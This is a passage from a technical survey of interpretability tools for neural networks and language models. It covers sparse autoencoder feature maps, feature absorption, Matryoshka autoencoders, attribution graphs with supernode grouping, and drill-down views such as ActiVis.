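ConceptViz labels each group with five keywords. To choose them, it treats all the descriptions in a group as one document and multiplies each word's share of that document by log(N/n), where N is the number of groups and n is the number that use the word. With 90 groups, a word that appears in three of them has a multiplier of log 30, or about 3.4. A word that appears in all 90 has a multiplier of log 1, or 0, so it can never become a keyword. The labels show how a group differs from the others, which isn't always what most of its members have in common.

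The map also gives every feature the same weight, although some are far more active than others. Across the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. On a map of 16,384 features, those ten would be 0.06% of the points. Zhang and Wang also found that the features with the largest shares of activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, so their positions on the map may be the least reliable.

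### From a query to a feature

A ConceptViz user types a concept. The tool compares it with the feature descriptions in all 26 layers and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest features. It ranks the layers by how many features each contributes to these lists, then recommends the layers with the best average rank.

In one example, an expert searched for plants and chose the fourth layer. On that layer's map, the expert zoomed from a "scientific" region to groups about food and then to an "environmental" group containing feature 983, which also fires on "plant" meaning a factory. Opening a feature shows the words it makes more or less likely and text samples from its whole range of activations. The user can then type new text to see which tokens activate it.

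Users can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. When the expert did this with a prompt about a beautiful garden, increasing feature 983 produced more plants and botanical words, and suppressing it produced more about the surroundings and the visitor's feelings. This is evidence that the direction affects the output, which text samples alone cannot provide. But it doesn't settle whether the feature represents the word "plant" or the botanical idea, since either could add plants to a story about a garden. A prompt about a factory, which can also be called a plant, would be a better test.

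ConceptViz also lets users compare its map of feature descriptions with the features' activations. In a second example, an expert selected the tokens "Superman" and "Batman" and asked which other features fired on them. Three of these features were in groups labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". The expert opened one of the three, feature 12945, and found that the texts that activated it most had nothing obvious in common. The feature's place on the map was based on its description, even though no short phrase fitted its behaviour.

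Feature 9638 lay close to the superhero feature the expert had started with. It fired on characters from entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that the superhero feature represented heroes in general and that 9638 represented characters from franchises. The names the expert typed in support the limit on 9638, but many more would be needed to show how general the superhero feature is.

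### The ConceptViz user study

Li and colleagues tested the tool on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models. Three had research experience in explaining AI systems. After a 20-minute introduction, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had another 20 minutes to choose their own topic and find and validate at least one feature for it. The session ended with a questionnaire and an interview.

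Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The map received 4.50 and steering 4.58. One student said that relevant and irrelevant features sometimes weren't far enough apart on the map, and that steering could take several attempts to produce anything useful.

These results show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not that it helped them understand the features correctly. The study didn't compare it with another tool, and Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose. Everyone had the same first task, so those choices could have shown whether different students chose the same feature and whether it responded to negative emotions. The students already knew about sparse autoencoders, so beginners might find the tool harder to learn.

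### Starting from a list of concepts

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, question whether a map should show every feature, since many are polysemantic or of low quality. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. Of the roughly 65,000 features per layer of Gemma-2-2b, it keeps those whose descriptions are similar enough to a listed concept, which by default means a cosine similarity above 0.5 between their embeddings.

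The tool therefore selects features by their descriptions but arranges them by their learned directions. It shows a UMAP layout beside a graph made by ball mapper, a simpler relative of the technique in TopoAct. Ball mapper draws a ball of a fixed radius around one feature, then around another that no ball covers yet, and continues until every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node in the graph, with an edge between two nodes if their balls share a feature.

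Suppose four features lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the radius is 1. A ball around 0 contains the features at 0 and 1, and a ball around 2 contains those at 1, 2 and 3. Each ball becomes a node in the graph, and the two nodes are linked because both contain the feature at 1. The tool reduces the radius by 10% at a time until no node has more than five features, so that people can read each node in full, unlike a ConceptViz group of 180.

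The graph can reveal errors in the UMAP layout. One node contains three features about music albums. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorts the distance between them. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and marks a border between food and animals. A zoomed-out UMAP view shows that these two categories are close, but the node shows which features connect them.

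A search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour in the same node. Yan and colleagues give this as an example of a relationship that persists across layers. The features' descriptions might also not match their directions, since the descriptions are about a broadcaster but the directions are close to that of an animal. Perhaps the features respond to "fox" in both senses. A user could check by following the tool's link to Neuronpedia and looking for the animal among the text samples.

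The evidence for the tool consists of examples like these, which its developers selected. They didn't run a user study or measure how often neighbours in the graph have related meanings. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic descriptions.

### A tree with named branches

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, also discard most features before organising the rest, but check the activations as well as the descriptions. They run a biology textbook through Gemma-2-2b and compare the activations with those for textbooks on world history and geology. They then shortlist up to 30,000 features that are more typical of the biology book or concentrated in particular parts of it.

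An automated judge then reads each feature's description and sentences that activate the feature. It checks whether the described concept appears in those sentences, whether the concept belongs to biology, and whether it fits the biology sentences better than the others. The judge also records which sentences support its decision, so a reader can trace a feature's place in the summary back to specific text.

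The features that pass become the leaves of a tree. Winnicki and colleagues embed the descriptions, reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and link two features only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Without this condition, a feature with a vague description such as "scientific terms" could become a neighbour of hundreds of others and join unrelated topics. The program then divides the features from the top down. It picks starting points that are far apart and assigns each feature to the nearest one, favouring assignments that keep linked features together. If a branch is too scattered or too weakly connected, the program chooses new starting points and tries again.

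Each branch also needs a name. The most typical members alone might suggest a name that is too narrow, so the naming step uses four kinds of evidence. For a branch about breathing, they might be:

- members near the centre, such as lungs and airways
- members at the extremes, such as the gills of fish
- items just beyond the boundary that the name should exclude, such as blood vessels
- individual features from the bottom of the branch, such as one for oxygen passing into the blood

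The individual features at the bottom of the tree anchor the summaries above them. Higher branches summarise lower ones, so small changes of meaning at each level could otherwise add up to a name at the top that has little to do with any feature. A user can also select several branches and use their features in other views. Winnicki and colleagues use the tree to merge features into supernodes when they draw a graph for a single sentence.

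Their measurements test a different summary of the same features, a graph that links features active in the same passages. When the passages were sentences, 87% of the total link weight was between features most associated with the same chapter. When the passages were whole chapters, the figure was 23%, presumably because a chapter is long enough to activate features from many topics. The sentence graph therefore reflects the textbook's organisation, but some of the agreement is probably due to the filter, which had favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book.

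None of these figures measures the quality of the tree. The tree groups features by description, while the graph links them by activation, and the two could differ considerably. Researchers could test the tree directly by measuring how often features in the same branch fire in the same sentences, or by asking people to match features to branch names.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Ward clustering and the biology tree impose a hierarchy on a finished list of features, but autoencoders also produce general and specific features themselves. In feature splitting, a concept with one feature in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one. For example, a feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when an autoencoder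 doubled in size, only a third of the larger one's features represented new concepts, and the rest resembled features in the smaller one.

Split features can still be easy for a reader to recognise, as with the features for "l" and "L", which Chanin and colleagues regard as a split of one feature for the letter. However, splitting affects maps based on activations. In an idealised model by Suvorikova and colleagues, the pieces of a split feature keep its direction but fire on separate inputs. The similarity of activation between the original and one piece is the square root of that piece's share of the original's squared activation. For four equal pieces, this is √0.25, or 0.5, and the similarity between any two pieces is 0. A map based on activations could therefore scatter the pieces, while one based on directions would put them all in the same place.

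Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature doesn't fire in certain cases because a more specific feature takes over its role. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 in the third layer of Gemma-2-2b seemed to fire on words starting with "s". It didn't fire on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter. Feature 1085, whose examples were all forms of "short", fired instead.

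Absorption happens because autoencoders are trained to use as few features as possible. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the word "short". The activation vector for "short" is then s + t. With a separate feature for each direction, the autoencoder needs two active features with a total activation of 2. It can also learn one feature that points along s + t, which needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the vector exactly, but training favours the second because it uses fewer features and less total activation. The general "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

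Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was active, and its direction for the specific feature combined the directions of both.

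The direction of feature 1085, the "short" feature, was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the direction for "starts with S" as that of feature 6510. On the word "short", however, its activation was about five times feature 6510's usual activation, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off feature 1085 affected the language model's choice of first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of feature 1085 that pointed towards "starts with S", switching off the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore carried the information about the letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

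### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the features in a fixed order and train several autoencoders of increasing size inside one another. The smallest might use the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

L = Σ_m |x − x̂_m|² + αL_aux

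Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features, and αL_aux is a standard auxiliary term. The early features have to reconstruct every input by themselves, so they tend to represent concepts useful for many inputs, and later features can add detail.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest autoencoder has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the general feature fires, the reconstruction is s and the squared error is |t|² = 1. If it does not fire, the reconstruction is 0 and the squared error is |s + t|² = 2. An ordinary autoencoder has no such penalty, because its "short" feature is always available to supply the missing s.

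Bussmann and colleagues use a small language model trained on children's stories to illustrate the problem. In an autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. They built an interactive tree that lets users follow such changes across six ordinary autoencoders with 30 to 10,000 features.

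On Gemma-2-2b, Matryoshka autoencoder features showed much less absorption and had more distinct directions than standard autoencoder features, but reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately. Both types of autoencoder used an average of 40 active features per token. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested order doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

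The nested order sorts features into levels but doesn't connect them into branches, so it can put a feature for female names before one for "Lily" without recording that the second belongs under the first. A tool could add this link by testing whether the general feature is active almost every time the specific one is. In an autoencoder with absorption, this test would fail in the cases where the link matters most, because the general feature would be inactive on "Lily". Matryoshka training could therefore make it easier to build a tree from recorded activations instead of descriptions.

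### How a wrong description spreads through a tree

A tree of descriptions places each feature using only its description, even if that description is wrong or incomplete. Winnicki and colleagues found a feature described as "yellow" that often fired in the same sentences as one for national parks. Most of these sentences were about Yellowstone. They could see this because the step that labels links between features compares sentences in which both features fire with sentences in which only one does. The tree would probably put the "yellow" feature among colours, without showing that it also responds to the name of a park.

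An error of this kind also affects the levels above. The misplaced feature's description counts as evidence for the wrong branch's name, and the correct branch is missing a member. If 5% of the descriptions in a ConceptViz map were badly wrong, about 820 features would be affected, or nine in an average group of 180. A reader looking through the group would see those nine descriptions fit its label, because the features were grouped by their descriptions.

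Errors in a tree of descriptions are harder to spot than those in CNNVis, where an expert noticed a misplaced unit because its image patches looked different from the others. A group in the tree can look coherent and still contain features that respond to unrelated text, so the user has to open individual features and read their samples to check.

Absorption causes errors even when a description fits nearly all the examples. "Words that start with S" is a reasonable description of feature 6510, so someone who wanted to know how the model spells "short" would look in a branch about letters, where feature 6510 would seem to be the answer. But the model uses a different feature to spell "short". That feature's description is about the word itself, which could put it in a distant branch about size or length.

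The safeguards in the biology tree address only part of the problem. Its anchors keep branch names close to the descriptions of individual features, so they can't correct a wrong description. The filter is more useful because it rejects features whose descriptions don't match the sentences that activate them. However, a description can match those sentences and still leave out other things that activate the feature. In SAE Semantic Explorer, a search for "fox" may also miss a fox feature if its description is about something else.

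*SAEExplainer* (2026) measures how often very different features receive nearly the same description, which is one kind of error. It takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and calculates what share of them have descriptions among the most similar 10% of all pairs. That share would be about 10% if directions and descriptions were unrelated, so a good set of descriptions should score well below that.

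A map could apply a similar check to each group by showing how similar its members' directions and activations are. Low activation similarity alone wouldn't be enough to reject a group, since the pieces of a split feature never fire together. But if the members had neither similar directions nor similar activations, their descriptions would be the only reason to group them, and a reader would know to check the text samples before relying on the label.

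## Grouped graphs for a single prompt

A map or tree of features summarizes what a language model can represent, but doesn't show how it reached a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with attribution graphs, each built for a single prompt. The nodes are mostly features that are active on that prompt, and the links estimate how much each node contributed to later nodes and to the model's next token. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which published both papers.

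Summit pools all the images of a class, so its graph can join part of one image's path to part of another's. A prompt-level graph avoids this because everything in it comes from a single run of the model. However, one graph can't show whether the same path recurs on other prompts.

### Replacing part of the model with features

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the activation vector at each token separately. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector, but not how an MLP layer computed it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one:

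a^ℓ = f(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, f sets values below a threshold to zero, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output.

Replacing the MLP layers with these predictions gives a "replacement model". The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of tests. These tests used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the research model.

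To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each predicted output and the real one. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to the others. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features explain the output. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which feeds later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation.

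### From activations to a readable graph

With the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The link from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the rate at which the target's input changes as that activation rises. The links into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 has a rate of 0.5, it contributes 2 to a "Texas" feature. An error node might contribute another 1 and a third node −0.5, for a total of 2.5. The "Texas" feature fires if this total exceeds its threshold.

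These links can be negative, unlike Summit's connections. In a graph for a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute values of the links into each node and divides them by their total, which turns them into shares. The influence of a path is the product of its shares. For example, a node that supplies 40% of the input to a node that supplies 50% of the output's input has an influence of 0.2 along that path. If A is the matrix of shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

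B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the links. One graph for an acronym had 55 nodes at this setting and 236 at a looser one. Because pruning uses absolute values, it can keep nodes that count against the model's answer as well as nodes that count for it.

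### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues inspected the features in the graph, labelled them and merged related ones into supernodes. In the diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, but that a shortcut operates alongside these steps.

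A reader can open a supernode to see its features, then open a feature to see the output tokens it promotes or suppresses and text samples from across its range of activations. To check the "Texas" step, a reader could look for samples about Texas that don't mention Dallas. If nearly all the feature samples mentioned Dallas, the supposed intermediate step might be another Dallas detector.

To test whether the model used these features to produce this answer, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activations of whole supernodes in the original model. They inhibited a supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values.

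| Change | Effect on other supernodes | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" hardly changes | not described here |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | not described here | words that are not capitals |

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with supernodes for California and Sacramento. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but needed stronger activations.

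The swap is good evidence for an intermediate step, because it changes the U.S. state while the prompt still mentions Dallas. The changes in other supernodes are weaker evidence, because the researchers hold part of the computation fixed during an intervention, so some direct effects have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. However, the test changes a whole supernode at once, so a "Texas" group with one irrelevant member could still pass.

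### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in these cases the findings cover only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error nodes limit a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its own input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than error nodes.

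One example graph from the research model, built with a cross-layer transcoder, had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph for the same prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph has shorter paths, so errors can interrupt them in fewer places.

Neither score shows whether the original model works the way the graph suggests. To test this, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.72. In a broader test, changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

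The method fails on some prompts. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer, "B", to a feature that fires on tokens after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

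The graphs also leave out inactive features unless the researcher adds them, although suppressing a feature can be an important step in the model's computation. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and questions switch them off.

### How merging can mislead

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and many of its features play similar roles. For example, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features fire on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them.

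They calculate the link from supernode S to supernode T as

Σ_{t∈T} e_t Σ_{s∈S} A′_{ts} / Σ_{t∈T} e_t

where A′ contains the links between individual nodes and e_t is the fraction of node t's input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula adds up the contributions from all members of S, then takes a weighted average over the members of T.

As in NeurFlow's tree, contributions of opposite sign can cancel out in such a sum, while adding absolute values would hide the difference in sign. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid cancellation by grouping features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, but features whose effects on one later node have the same sign may have opposite effects on another.

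Merging can also create a path that none of the features follow. Suppose one "Texas" feature receives input from "Dallas" but has no effect on "say Austin", while another promotes "say Austin" but gets its own input from an error node. The merged graph would still show a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin". Summit has the same problem, but there it comes from merging images rather than features. In the actual Dallas graph, inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "say Austin", which is evidence that the path is not just an artifact of merging.

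Labels affect the groups too, because researchers usually label features before merging them. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they first labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The text samples fit both labels. The researchers could correct the mistake because they had measured the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With the wrong label, they might have merged the feature with the later ones that represent sums ending in 5, leaving a step out of the diagram.

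Two careful analysts could also group the same features differently. The "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, as well as polysemantic features, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. An analyst studying how the model recognises a name would have good reason to separate these features, but one studying how it gets from Jordan to basketball might not. Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

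Readers can also make their own groups. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for models that have transcoders, displays them in the interface from the original papers, and lets users annotate them and change feature activations. Neuronpedia has a public version of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2b, with supernodes made by hand.

### Grouping features by optimal transport

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate merging by clustering features by their directions or links, but found that no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead compares the contexts in which features fire. It uses SAE features rather than transcoder features, and tests the method on Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

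They describe each feature by up to 500 token positions where it is most active, weighted by the strength of its activation. Features in different layers have activation vectors that can't be compared directly, so they represent each position by the model's vectors from all layers joined together. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other, known as the Wasserstein distance:

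D(i, j) = min_π Σ_{p,q} π_{pq} c(p, q)

Here c(p, q) is the distance between two positions, and π_{pq} is the amount of weight moved from p to q.

For example, suppose feature A fires equally in contexts at 0 and 10 on a line, while feature B fires only at 5. Both have an average position of 5, so comparing averages would give a distance of 0. Turning A into B requires moving all of A's weight by 5, so the Wasserstein distance is 5. The method calculates this distance for every pair of features in a graph, then repeatedly merges the closest groups until it reaches the number of supernodes the user chose.

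To evaluate the supernodes, the researchers built graphs for 200 prompts. A language model read about half of a sample of a supernode's features and wrote one caption for them. It then tried to pick out the other half from a mix with an equal number of features from outside the supernode. Random guessing should be right about half the time.

| Grouping method | Gemma, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
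|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Average of the same contexts | 0.564 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| Angle between directions | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Distance between scaled directions | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| Grouping by a language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | – | – |
| Attribution | 0.503 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.654 |

Optimal transport did best in three of the four settings and essentially tied in the other. But a score of about 0.6 on Gemma means the captions helped the judge only moderately. The test also skips supernodes with fewer than two features, so it doesn't penalise a method for leaving difficult features on their own.

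The same distance can match features between layers. For neighbouring layers of Gemma, a language model judged 58.6% of the matches to be similar in meaning, compared with 27.2% for the best method that didn't use this approach. Averaging each feature's contexts gave 55.2%, so most of the improvement came from using the contexts rather than from the more elaborate distance. Between layers 12 and 25, averaging did better (39.6% against 33.6%). The judge compared descriptions based on activating tokens, which probably favours methods that compare where features activate.

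For the Dallas prompt, the method reduced 50 nodes to seven supernodes. Cao, Do and Thai found them similar to the manual groups on Neuronpedia, with an additional role for contexts about government and US courts. They compared the two sets of groups by eye and did not intervene on the supernodes.

More seriously, the distance between two features is the same for every prompt. The three "Digital" features belong together in a prompt about an acronym, but might need to be separate in one about capital letters. The method also ignores how features affect later nodes, so it could merge two that fire in the same contexts but have opposite effects. It is probably more useful for proposing groups than for choosing the final ones.

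*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) comes closer to grouping features by their roles. It measures how features respond to a set of related prompts that vary the concepts involved, then groups those that respond similarly. The resulting subgraphs had a completeness of 83% and a replacement score of 54%. These scores mainly measure which features a subgraph keeps, so they give little evidence about whether the features are grouped correctly.

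In its tests with different cities and states, about 64% of early-layer features carried over from one prompt to another. Features that promote a particular answer were more specialised and appeared in later layers. A summary of the work reports that, on two graphs about capitals, the method outperformed geometric clustering on measures of interpretability.

### Combining graphs across prompts

A supernode built from one prompt may not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only "say during" features that were each active on some of the prompts. Counting individual features across prompts, as Summit counts units across images, could therefore miss a role that is present in every prompt but filled by different features.

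Cao, Do and Thai instead combine groups across prompts on which the model behaves similarly. They build and compress a graph for each prompt, then count how often two features share a supernode. They convert this count to a Jaccard similarity, the measure that NeuroCartography uses to compare units. Clustering the features by this similarity produces groups that recur across the prompts. For prompts with increasing sequences of numbers, one group detected opening brackets and another continued patterns from earlier in the text. Because the similarity depends on the supernodes in each graph, a grouping mistake that the method repeats will look like a reliable pattern.

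Ameisen and colleagues combine links in a different way. The transcoder's weights give a fixed direct connection V_ij from feature i to feature j, but many large connections are irrelevant because the two features never fire together. To reduce these, the researchers calculate

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where a_i and a_j are the activations and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of i, with more weight on tokens where j is strongly active, so it is 0 if the features never fire together. This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from firing, the formula also gives 0 and hides the suppression. It also omits connections that pass through attention.

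*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* compares the shapes of 99 graphs without matching their features. In every graph, one node influenced another both directly and through a third more often than in random graphs with comparable numbers of links. The Dallas graph, for example, has a direct route alongside the one through Texas. This suggests that parallel routes are common, but part of the effect may come from how the graphs are built, since a feature's output can reach many later layers directly.

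## How drill-down views connect a group to its units and inputs

A user can open a group only if the tool has kept the data behind it. Most tools keep just part of that data. Summit, for instance, shows ten image patches when the user points at a unit, but it doesn't show the photographs it counted. Developers usually decide what to keep before anyone uses the tool, so their choices limit the questions users can answer.

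### What a tool has to store

A complete drill-down needs four kinds of record. Group membership lists the units, features or activation vectors in each group. Activations for each unit and input connect the members to images or text. Positions show which image patch or token produced each activation. The settings needed to rebuild the groups include the network version, the layer, the sample of inputs, the clustering method and its random seed, and any manual changes.

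These records vary widely in size. InceptionV1's nine main layers have 5,488 units, and ImageNet's training set has about 1.2 million images. Storing each unit's highest activation on every image takes 5,488 × 1.2 million, or about 6.6 billion, numbers. At four bytes each, that is 26 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

| Record | Entries | Approximate size | What a user can look up |
|---|---|---|---|
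| Group of each unit | 5,488 | 11 KB | The members of a group |
| 200 strongest images for each unit | 1.1 million | 9 MB | What excites a unit most |
| Maximum for each unit and image | 6.6 billion | 26 GB | How strongly any unit responded to any image |
| Position of each maximum | 6.6 billion | 13 GB | Where each unit responded most |
| Every activation | 1.5 trillion | 6 TB | Everywhere that each unit fired |

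The sizes assume two bytes for a group number or a position, and eight bytes for an image number together with its activation.

Keeping only the 200 strongest images for each unit reduces the number of entries by a factor of 6,000, but discards the unit's responses to all other images. An image missing from a unit's list may have ranked 201st out of 1.2 million, or it may not have activated the unit at all. The lists also lack the data needed to calculate a unit's average activation for each class, so they can't be used to rebuild groups like those in CNNVis.

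The lists are even less useful for finding the units that responded to a particular image. They have 1.1 million entries for 1.2 million images, so an image appears on fewer than one list on average. If the entries were distributed at random, about 40% of the images would not appear on any list.

A program can fill some of these gaps by running an image through the network again when a user asks about it. This is quick for one image and gives all of its activations, if the developer has kept the network, the image and the exact steps for preparing it. Answering questions about the whole dataset is still slow, because computing all the activation maps can take hours, as it did for NeuroCartography.

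SAE features take less space to store because most of them are zero on any given token. Kerrigan and colleagues' example in SAEfarer uses an autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which only eight are active on each token. Storing the strength of every feature would take about 25 GB per million tokens. Storing only the active ones, with two bytes for each feature's number and four for its strength, would take 48 MB. A developer can therefore often keep the complete record of feature activations, even for a large collection of text.

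### Single inputs beside their groups: ActiVis

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed the tool *ActiVis* with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Some of these people studied a model by following a familiar input through it, while others compared subsets of the data, such as articles on different topics. ActiVis supports both approaches in one table, where each column is a unit and each row is either a single input or the average of a subset. Darker circles mark stronger activations.

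The program calculates the subset rows with matrix multiplication:

M = D⁻¹ Sᵀ A

A contains the activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. S has a 1 wherever an input belongs to a subset and a 0 elsewhere, and an input can belong to several subsets. Multiplying the two matrices adds up each unit's activations in each subset, and D⁻¹ divides each total by the subset's size. The calculation takes roughly as long as testing the model on the same data.

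S records which inputs belong to each subset and A records their activations, so a program that keeps both can trace any average back to its inputs. When a user points at a subset's row in ActiVis, the tool highlights the subset's members in a t-SNE layout. Clicking a member adds it to the table as a new row, so the user can compare it with the subset's average.

Facebook's datasets were too large to display in full, so ActiVis stores activations only for the layers that a developer selects. By default it shows a sample of about 1,000 inputs, to which users can add their own examples. Kahng and colleagues tested the tool on a dataset with 5 million training examples. A sample of 1,000 would contain only one in 5,000 of them, so an average could include many unusual inputs that the user never gets to inspect. Creating a new subset is also slow, because the program has to reload the dataset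 to find its members.

In an invented example, a user named Susan uses the table to investigate errors in a model that sorts questions into six categories. She notices that the model labels many questions about numbers as requests for descriptions. Several of these questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She creates a subset of all questions that begin this way and adds it to the table. The subset's average activations show no clear pattern, which suggests to her that the model cannot tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart.

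This conclusion goes too far. "What is" questions belong to several categories, so their average would mix several patterns even if the model separated the categories perfectly. To test her idea, Susan could split the subset by correct category and compare the rows.

Facebook made ActiVis available on its internal machine learning platform, where developers could add it to a model with three function calls. Kahng and colleagues held hour-long sessions with three employees, who used the tool on their own text models. Two software engineers liked being able to add test sentences, such as "Let's take a cab" for a model that should detect requests for transport. A data scientist found texts that seemed very different but produced similar activations, as well as units that never fired. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether this improved the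 model.

### From clusters of units to clusters of words: RNNVis

Text allows a more direct link between groups and inputs, because a tool can show the words themselves. RNNVis, the tool by Ming and colleagues, does this for networks that read one word at a time and update a memory vector. It describes the effect of a word w by the average change in the memory vector h when the network reads it:

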